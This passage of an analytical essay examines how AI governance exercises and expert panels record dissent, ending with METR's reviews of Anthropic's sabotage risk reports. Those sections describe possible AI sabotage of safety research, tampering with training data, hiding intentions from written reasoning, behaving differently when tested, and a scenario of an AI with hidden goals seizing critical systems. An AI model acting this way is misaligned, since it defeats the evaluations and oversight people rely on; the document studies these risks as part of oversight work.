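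Respondents did not expect to get what they wanted. For example, 86% thought strong global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. They rated citizens' panels on AI similarly. On the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, 84% called adequate enforcement funding important for the law to keep up with the technology. Four in five rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

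To measure agreement, Ojanen and colleagues found the two neighbouring points on the scale that together drew the most answers. They recorded high consensus if these points held about 80% of the answers, medium from 70%, low from 60%, and none below that. The table gives head counts calculated from their percentages.

| Item | Against or unlikely | Neutral | For or likely | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
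| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up (probability) | 0 | 4 | 18 | High |
| Governments will severely restrict larger models over safety (probability) | 10 | 9 | 3 | High |
| The same restrictions (desirability) | 5 | 6 | 10 | Low |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI (importance) | 4 | 3 | 11 | Low |
| The EU should regulate AI's chips and computing power (agreement) | 4 | 4 | 11 | None |

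The labels are a poor guide to disagreement. The second row counts as high consensus because nine people chose "neutral" and nine chose "unlikely", which are neighbouring points on the scale. The last two rows are almost identical, but only one is labelled a consensus. The label for the desirability of severe restrictions, "low consensus, desirable to neutral", does not show that about a quarter of the respondents thought them undesirable. The article does print the full distributions, so readers can check the labels against them.

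Respondents continued to disagree about whether to regulate chips and computing power, whether other countries would copy the EU's rules, and whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the risks of the most advanced AI. The last question is closest to the dispute between the forecasters. Asked to pick up to three prominent risks, 12 of the 22 first-round respondents chose the concentration of power in AI companies and only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI. In the written comments, Ojanen and colleagues found a split between people worried about harm to society in the near to medium term and people worried about humanity's survival. They quote respondents who find the safety debate too narrow but none who makes the case for the other side, so readers learn how many respondents held the minority view but few of their reasons.

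The second round could have drawn those reasons out, but Ojanen and colleagues included only general findings from the first in its questionnaire, partly because there was so much text and partly because they had let new people join. They rightly argue that a Policy Delphi is meant to collect a range of options, not to push people towards agreement, but Turoff's later rounds are also meant to let people test the other side's reasons. Without that, the exercise was closer to two linked surveys, and nobody with a minority view learned why the others rejected it.

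Another weakness is that only three respondents came from industry. One of them called the AI Act "too complex, definitions too broad and ambiguous", which may be a common opinion among companies, but three people cannot show that. Ojanen and colleagues accept that the mix of respondents may have inflated support for formal regulation. They think this matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. They may be right, but they are guessing the views of people they failed to recruit, and a company might equally prefer a vague law that nobody enforces. The researchers also note that the study covers only Europe and only experts, and that the ranking questions were hard to answer. They dropped one question because respondents had interpreted it differently.

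### Who chose the futures

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote its first scenarios for AI in 2030. Its staff began with five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed.

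GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates an earlier set of scenarios. The office wrote it with the science department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. After peer review, the team made job losses a separate uncertainty. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties. A high security score means that AI mostly does what people intend and misuse is limited.

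| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A vote for the most diverse and informative scenarios gives dissenting futures a better chance than a vote for the likeliest. This may be one reason why a British government document includes Take-Off, a scenario in which an AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems. But GO-Science treats estimates of likelihood as out of scope and does not report what its contributors expected, so readers cannot tell whether the vote kept any scenario that most contributors thought unlikely. Its account of the vote also does not describe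 the eight scenarios that lost.

The OECD's scenarios answer that question better. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only what AI will be able to do, and describes four paths in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The team interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics. Their expectations for 2030 matched the two middle paths, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and the paper keeps the two extreme paths as well.

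It also gives arguments for and against each path. In favour of a stall, Hobbs and colleagues point out that larger models may be bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped, and that AI research has gone through "winters" before. The argument against a stall is that some useful innovation is likely over five years. They add historical parallels, such as passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. This is a fuller record of a dissenting future than GO-Science provides. Its weakness is that it reports the interviews only as what "some experts" thought, so readers cannot ask the sceptics among them for more detail.

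GO-Science has no scenario in which progress stops. Even its lowest capability score stands for AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. In both the GO-Science and OECD sets, the middle path has AI finishing tasks that would take a person about a month. Such similarities are not independent confirmation, because the two sets have people in common. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, is also listed among the outside experts who advised GO-Science, and the OECD interviewed someone from the AI Security Institute.

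The acknowledgements in the British update name 13 departments and agencies and 16 outside experts from universities, think tanks and companies such as Google DeepMind and IBM. No trade union is listed, although labour displacement is one of the six uncertainties. The first set of scenarios came with a public engagement exercise, which the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes as exploring what people thought of them. The public could react to the five futures but had not chosen the uncertainties behind them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, quote Selin, who wrote the Arizona scenes, as saying that scenarios are "always selective and political".

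### How the scenarios compare with 2026

Hobbs and colleagues made their paths easier to check by attaching numbers to them. One number is the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In October 2025, the cutoff for their information, it was about two hours and had been doubling about every seven months. If progress stalled, it would level off at four hours.

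The paper came out in February 2026. The figure reached 12 hours that month, according to METR estimates that GO-Science cites. Under the paper's assumptions, even the fastest path, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, would have reached only about four hours by the spring. So on this measure AI progressed faster than in any of the scenarios. The measure is narrow, since software is easy to check and therefore easy to train on, and estimates for such long tasks are rough. The fastest path also leads to tasks of more than a month by 2030, so AI could still end up within the scenarios' range.

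Mathematics has moved just as fast. Hobbs and colleagues reported that AI's score on the FrontierMath problems had risen from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Todd reports that by the autumn of 2026 it was above 90% and AI was solving open problems. In GO-Science's two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation but remains poor at producing novel insights. It also outperforms experts in mathematics only in the faster scenarios. Four months after publication, AI had gone beyond what two of the five scenarios allow for 2030, at least in mathematics.

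People who expect a slowdown could still be right. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, and none of their reasons for a stall requires it to start in 2025. But the stall they described, in which the AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025, is no longer possible. A new edition should keep their reasons and raise the level at which progress might stop.

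The British scenarios also leave out the combination of high capability and low adoption. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, because GO-Science generally assumed that better AI leads to wider use. It lists this among the limitations and accepts that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could hold adoption back. So far, 2026 has looked more like the missing combination, with very fast gains in ability and little effect on growth or employment, though that could change well before 2030. Sceptics commonly expect AI to be very capable but slow to change the economy, and a department can't use these scenarios to test its plans against that outcome. The set also leaves out an optimistic view, since the only scenario with maximum capability has the worst possible security score.

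The Delphi respondents were not asked for forecasts as precise as these. Ojanen and colleagues say the prediction that large models would face no firm restrictions had come true by the time they wrote, but it covered "the next few years", which are not over.

### What officials did with the results

No institution had promised to reply to the Policy Delphi, although people from the Commission and the Parliament took part in both rounds. The results were also published late, in December 2025, a year and a half after the second round closed. By then the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Ojanen and colleagues fear could remove some of the enforcement powers their respondents thought essential. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the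 Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission may have had good reasons for the delay, but it did not present them as a response to the panel.

GO-Science says that departments across government used its first set of scenarios to test their policies. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each scenario would mean for health and care. GO-Science explains how the department adapted the scenarios but does not name any policy that changed.

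The department also assumed high AI capability and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Events since then make that look sensible. But the scenario set was designed to challenge assumptions, and the department dropped both of its slow-progress scenarios at the start, so it did not test the health service's plans against AI that falls short of expectations. Officials who drop a scenario could at least record why, and what evidence would lead them to restore it.

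The OECD advises governments to consider the full range of paths, but no government has to follow this advice or explain why it hasn't. The advice fits the organisation's framework for anticipatory governance, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) had already applied to AI in *Steering AI's Future*. The paper has had one definite use. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large international panel of experts.

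## How international expert panels on AI record disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, which drew on the OECD's scenarios, borrows its method from climate science. Governments nominate experts, the experts review published research, and all the governments receive the same report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked this way since its first assessment in 1990. In a well-known case, the IPCC agreed on its 2007 estimate of sea-level rise by leaving out a danger that nobody understood well.

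### The sea-level estimate of 2007

The IPCC projected in 2007 that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of mountain glaciers, and melting and snowfall on the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. The IPCC assumed that ice would flow from these sheets into the sea at the same rate as from 1993 to 2003.

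Scientists already knew that the flow could speed up, because the glaciers behind the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica began to move several times faster when it broke apart in 2002. But the computer models of the time could not reproduce this, so the authors had hardly any published forecasts to assess. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later studied how the authors had worked and found that the authors gave no estimate for West Antarctica because they could not agree on one.

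The summary for policymakers stated that the IPCC could not give an upper bound for sea-level rise, and that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres. But readers could easily quote the range without this caveat, and its top, 59 centimetres, was well below the 88 centimetres in the IPCC's 2001 report. Someone designing a sea wall needs to know the worst plausible case and could mistake 59 centimetres for it.

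A panel can reasonably refuse to invent a number, but anyone who then uses the published range treats the danger it leaves out as zero. In *Science* that year, Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another consensus.

Later IPCC reports gave the danger more room.

| IPCC report | Projected rise | Faster loss of ice |
|---|---|---|
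| 2007 | 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s | No upper bound; perhaps 10 to 20 cm more |
| 2013 | 28 to 98 cm by 2100 | Collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 28 to 101 cm by 2100 | A rise of nearly 2 m cannot be ruled out if emissions are very high (low confidence) |

The IPCC's 2021 climate report kept its likely range for sea level rise and gave a separate estimate, labelled low confidence, that included the poorly understood risk of rapid ice-sheet collapse. That estimate was based partly on a survey that asked ice specialists for their own estimates. Some later modelling suggests that the fastest kind of collapse is less likely this century than scientists had feared. The separate estimate would be useful even if the collapse never came, because engineers who have seen it can build sea walls that can be raised later.

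Under the IPCC's procedures, authors should describe differing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. If governments cannot agree when they approve a report, the IPCC must explain the differing views and record them on request.

### Ireland's notes on the first AI report

Governments commissioned a similar review of AI at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), appeared six months later. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed public warnings about extinction, chaired the project and had final responsibility for the text. Sixteen people wrote it, with 26 senior advisers. An advisory panel of 32 people, nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, helped set its scope and commented on the full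 draft.

Bengio and the secretariat tried to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. Members who still had differing views on the near-final draft could have them noted on a page headed "Differing views". The page has two notes, both by Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

In his first note, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did. Policymakers might then take the report less seriously, he thought. In his second note, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments carried out before AI systems are deployed, and called their absence a significant omission.

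The only dissent on record, Seoighe's, was partly a plea for less alarm. He thought the report overstated some dangers and neglected others, whereas Lucy Deane, in the earlier case of asbestos, was the one who saw more danger. His complaint about the report's tone seems only partly fair, since the conclusion mentions "both very positive and very negative outcomes" and states that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But the report's remit was safety, and most of its pages are about what could go wrong.

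The record does well on the first two of the four questions, because anyone can see who objected and why, which no Danish panel's document allows. It does less well on the third, because no reply accompanies the notes. Bengio wrote in his note that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, but he did not mention the charge that the result was unbalanced.

The other 31 members' silence is weak evidence that they agreed. Each note lists the member's country beside their name, so a scientist who signed one might seem to speak for a government. The page also offers this option only to the advisory panel. The senior advisers, including Stuart Russell, who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about such warnings, had no obvious place to object to the final wording.

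The contributors wrote in the conclusion that they differed on "several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and the remedies. They also wrote that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were, including mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and a loss of human control. They did not report how many contributors held each view.

The panels recorded disagreement better on narrower questions. For example, they included a short debate on whether an AI system can ever be completely fair. One side cites mathematical results showing that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and the other cites experiments in which researchers reduced unequal treatment without losing much accuracy. Readers can follow the references on both sides and judge the argument without knowing which contributors held which view.

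### The reports of 2025 and 2026

The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. Neither seems to have kept a page of differing views, so disagreement now appears only in the main text, in the authors' words.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 usefully distinguishes three groups of experts on loss of control: those who find it implausible, those who think it likely, and those who consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. People who describe the dispute as one between believers and sceptics can easily overlook the third group.

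The 2026 report treats jobs in a similar way. According to the report, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, while others think widespread automation could push down both employment and wages. This one-sentence summary gives a minister the substance of the dispute, but it doesn't show which view is more common or whether any of the report's contributors think it puts their side badly. In 2024, Seoighe could make that kind of complaint under his own name.

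### The UN panel's broad consensus

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, without recommending policies. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

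The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The document has no signed notes and does not list the points on which members differed. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably "unanimous") agreement.

Ressa was franker about what was lost in reaching consensus. She told the General Assembly on 19 June that "consensus has a cost", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they build towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch on 1 July, she described it as "the minimum we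 all agree on", according to another United Nations transcript.

That doesn't fit well with the disclaimer, because if the text were the minimum that all 40 accept, every member could endorse every point. More probably, some members accepted sentences they disliked and others gave up sentences they wanted. Ressa's remarks concern only the sentences given up, and governments have no way to find out what those were. In 2007 the IPCC at least told its readers which danger it had left out.

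Bengio's account of the drafting shows that members had many chances to object. Seven working groups wrote the main chapters, and any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions, and its meetings were also open. But the writing took about a month and a half, according to Ressa. Haste made the record of disagreement worse for the Danish panels, which wrote overnight, and for the French working group, which ran out of time.

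The panel's rules may also be to blame. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the founding resolution did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides such matters. So nobody had given the new panel a rule like the one under which Seoighe's notes appeared.

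### Three disputes in the UN report

The panel did record some disagreement, with mixed results. On AI and elections, its members describe cloned voices in robocalls, false recordings of politicians, and the annulment of Romania's presidential election. They then write that "some experts" see AI-enabled interference in such examples while others contest this, but they don't give the others' reasons. Fifteen pages earlier, they had stated without qualification that there are documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, so an official who stopped reading there would not know that the matter was in dispute.

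Employment is a second case. An American study found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel helpfully gives both findings, but treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the difference could also come from whom the researchers counted and how, since the American figure covers only one age group. A labour economist who doubted the panel's explanation would have had no place to object.

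The third is loss of control, where the dispute has mostly disappeared from the panel's report. The panel warns in several places that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the risk grows as people give AI systems more independence. Loss of control is not among the seven areas in which the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, which include productivity, jobs, and the use of AI by terrorists to make biological weapons. Yet Bengio and colleagues had written two years earlier that experts disagreed on how likely loss of control was, and the 2025 report had described three camps. Evidence of AI systems disobeying instructions has grown since, so some experts may have changed their minds, but the panel does not report that they have.

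The UN report is not independent confirmation of the earlier series. Besides Bengio, at least three of the panel's 40 members had worked on the 2024 interim report, and the panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition.

### The critics and the reply they have not had

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published an objection, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a body created to document disagreement had produced "a smoothed broad consensus". They write that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that showing where they do is much of the purpose of such a panel. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

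Tucker and colleagues quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the original. The panel wrote that it did not *expect* any member to endorse everything, so some may. Tucker and colleagues also don't identify a particular dispute that the panel smoothed over, though the passages on elections, jobs and loss of control suggest that they could have found some.

They also think the panel gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems, and they suspect that this reflects the interests of prominent members. The claim that existing harms get too little space seems overstated, as the panel devotes long passages to children's safety, deepfakes, surveillance and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. Their criticism of the panel's evidence is stronger. The panel warns that developers design most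 of the safety tests of their own models, but it relies on results from developers and people close to them without explaining how it corrects for this.

Tucker and colleagues think the report contains too much about catastrophe, whereas Ressa says negotiation moved the text away from the most alarming claims. Both could be right if the members who drafted the report were more worried than most experts but still had to compromise. A list of the positions that members argued for unsuccessfully would help settle the question.

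They make five proposals. The first three are for the panel itself:

- Publish a method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions.
- Publish summaries of meetings, the evidence submitted, and replies to comments from experts.
- Where there is no consensus, set out the competing views with the basis for each, and use consistent terms for how strong the evidence is.

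The other two recommendations are for the UN and its member states. The first is to have panel members fully declare their interests, with a standing committee to manage conflicts. The second is to pool funding and clearly separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

The proposal on competing views would help a minority view of risk more than the other proposals would, and it needs no new institution. Consistent terms for confidence are also useful, but the IPCC already had them in 2007. A panel can use such terms only to say how sure it is of what it has included, so they don't cover a danger it has left out of the calculation.

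Neither the panel nor the UN appears to have answered the charge about disagreement. Ressa's remarks on the drawbacks of consensus came before the article, so they can't have been a response to it. The criticism of the panel's independence has had more effect. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest, after an investigation of links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are a reason to record disagreements, because outsiders could then check whether the rejected positions were ones that donors would have disliked.

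The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still has time to change its procedure. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, it will hold consultations and publish shorter briefs on particular subjects before the next annual report, which is due to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts.

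### What each form of wording tells a minister

Suppose a minister has an hour to read what the experts think before deciding whether to fund a national body that tests AI models.

A signed objection like Seoighe's is the easiest to follow up. The minister's staff can ask him what he would have written instead and whether his reasons apply to their country. But one signature doesn't show how many others agreed. Signing also takes some courage, and it favours people with secure jobs and governments that don't mind. If the minister read the notes page as a survey of opinion, he or she would conclude that the 2024 report's only problems were its gloom and a few missing topics.

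Attributing a view to "some experts" protects people who would not put their names to it, and it can cover views from outside the panel. On its own, the phrase is nearly useless because it could mean two professors or half the field, so a panel can use it to make a fringe opinion look respectable or a common one look marginal. It is much more useful when the panel adds reasons and references, as the 2024 authors did on fairness. A minister can then ask which argument applies to the decision. For a testing body, it matters a good deal whether experts doubt that AI is dangerous or doubt that tests would detect the danger.

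Governments need numerical forecasts to set budgets, but no single forecast of AI's economic effects is safe to plan on. The UN panel reports that these forecasts span an order of magnitude. Cautious estimates are that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and intermediate ones are that it will make the economy 5% to 7% larger. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero. These figures measure different things, and the panel does not convert them to a common scale.

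The panel then offers a median from a large survey of economists and others, meant to anchor the range, but describes it inconsistently. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, while the footnote gives it as total productivity growth from all sources. The first reading implies a boom and the second only a modest improvement. More usefully, the footnote reports that most of the disagreement was between experts who assumed the same rate of AI progress but differed on how the economy would absorb it. Waiting for better AI models therefore probably won't settle the disagreement.

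A range can also hide two camps. Summarizing the two groups' medians in the 2023 forecasting study as "0.12% to 20%" would have suggested a group of uncertain people, when most of them were fairly sure of opposite things. Readers need to know how the answers cluster. An anonymous ballot on the ten most disputed sentences would have shown the UN panel's readers how its members' views clustered, without asking any of the 40 members to sign an objection.

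## Dissent in the evaluation of frontier AI models

The UN panel had to rely on developers for much of its evidence about safety. The people best placed to dispute that evidence are those who have seen it in private, namely the developers' own staff and the few outside evaluators the developers let in.

### From testing to release

Before a company releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, its staff test what the model can do. They look especially for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Outside evaluators sometimes run tests too, and governments now see some models early. Some companies also write a risk report, in which staff argue how much danger remains, given the test results and safeguards. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model.

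An outside evaluator who disagrees can report a worrying test result or dispute the reasoning in the risk report, but has no vote on the release. Risk reports have also tended to come out after the release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published its risk report on the model in October. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic planned from the start to publish the report shortly after launch, and METR (2026) published its review about five weeks after launch. By then, a reviewer who found a serious flaw could have urged Anthropic to withdraw the model, but not to delay its release.

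### Two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic (2025) wrote the report on Opus 4 as practice, expecting to need such a document only for models much more capable of doing AI research. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, and left out harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help.

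Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability, because it did not think anyone understood the nine pathways well enough to agree on one. The argument relied heavily on three claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at long and complex tasks.
2. It cannot reliably hide what it is doing on such tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

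In August 2025, Anthropic sent a draft for review to its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and to METR, which had no financial relationship with the company. The Alignment Stress-Testing Team, like Anthropic's technical staff more broadly, could read everything cut from the public version.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the uncut report, the internal team's draft review and samples of test data. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company knew of no reason why the model's test scores would be unusually misleading. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

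METR also wanted to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the end of its review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the answers, but one interview is a weak check on a whole company.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could review its text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR understood the review as a check for leaks, not an approval of its conclusions, but that understanding was informal.

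### What the reviewers disputed

Both sets of reviewers accepted that the risk was low. The report's lead author said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the internal team "disagreed on some of our framings but agreed with the conclusion".

METR's review shows more precisely how a reviewer can accept a conclusion and still dispute the argument for it. METR rated the reasoning and the evidence behind each claim separately, and graded every problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem was one that would probably change the main conclusion. METR found none of those, but it listed nine minor problems and three significant ones:

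- **Hidden motives.** Anthropic expected a model with dangerous goals to give itself away in the reasoning it writes down while working. METR thought that simple harmful tendencies might not show up there.
- **Behaviour in tests.** METR thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not recognised tests of its behaviour and acted differently in them.
- **Missing explanation.** For two of the nine pathways, which involved sabotaging safety research and tampering with the training data of later models, Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of the sabotage.

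METR agreed with the first of Anthropic's three claims and "mostly" with the other two. It said its main disagreement had slightly lowered its confidence in the overall conclusion. Anyone who read only that conclusion would have missed these details, so grading agreement claim by claim is worth copying. It has only been tried on mild disagreement, though, and the pilot does not show how Anthropic would have treated a reviewer who thought Opus 4 too dangerous to use.

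### What Anthropic changed

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. Anthropic revised its report to address many of them, and METR then revised its review, dropping some problems and adding others.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a factual mistake in its report. METR asked whether training could have discouraged the model from revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It attributed the mistake to miscommunication among its staff. Nobody at the Danish gene therapy conference had the job of checking the experts' answers in this way.

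In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the announcement that accompanied the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that working with the reviewers had supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They largely agreed with both reviews but did "not endorse every concern", and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements. They chose to publish without waiting for consensus, so both reviews appeared alongside the report with their objections intact.

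The announcement does not list the concerns that Bowman and colleagues rejected, so a reader cannot tell how they would have answered each of METR's objections. INRA's director general had to explain in writing how she interpreted the working group's advice on GM vines, whereas Anthropic had not promised its reviewers such an explanation.

Some later evidence supports METR's caution about tests. Anthropic noted in the report that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had shown warning signs of recognising when they were being tested. That does not show that Opus 4 had done the same, but it makes METR's objection more important for later reports. Anthropic did not extend its conclusion to the two newer models.

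### The reviews of 2026

Since early 2026, Anthropic's policy has been to publish a risk report every three to six months. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review by outsiders.

METR's sharpest criticism so far concerned the section on AI that automates AI research in the first of these reports, from February 2026. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the section's conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see METR's objections as they stood before Anthropic responded.

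The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal. The table compares the 2025 review with three documents from the autumn of 2026. One is METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026). The other two each review a section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and METR wrote the newest, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

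| Published | Subject | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Uncut report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Could review it before publication; changed nothing |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final text |
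| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August report | Internal version of the report and much other private data | Could redact non-public information |

The evaluation of Mythos 5.1 is the only one of the four that METR did as part of the checks before a release, and the only one whose text Anthropic could edit. METR did it unpaid and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, adding a few tests of its own.

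In the newest review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters because an early warning is meant to prompt preparations while the risk is still low.

The dispute is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.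 The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two, much as the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range hid the danger outside it.

Most of the evidence that might settle the matter is secret. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a fair reason, since a risk report that speeds up a race could itself do harm. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list important evidence it could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know that METR disagreed and roughly why, but they can't check who was right.

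Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. METR therefore did its reviews by agreement with the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That may catch some errors, but the reviewer is a version of the system under assessment.

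METR had more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, but also that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the large Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

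Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, roughly those that could harm society on a large scale. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked for evaluators early and found none who qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, though METR was running only a few tests.

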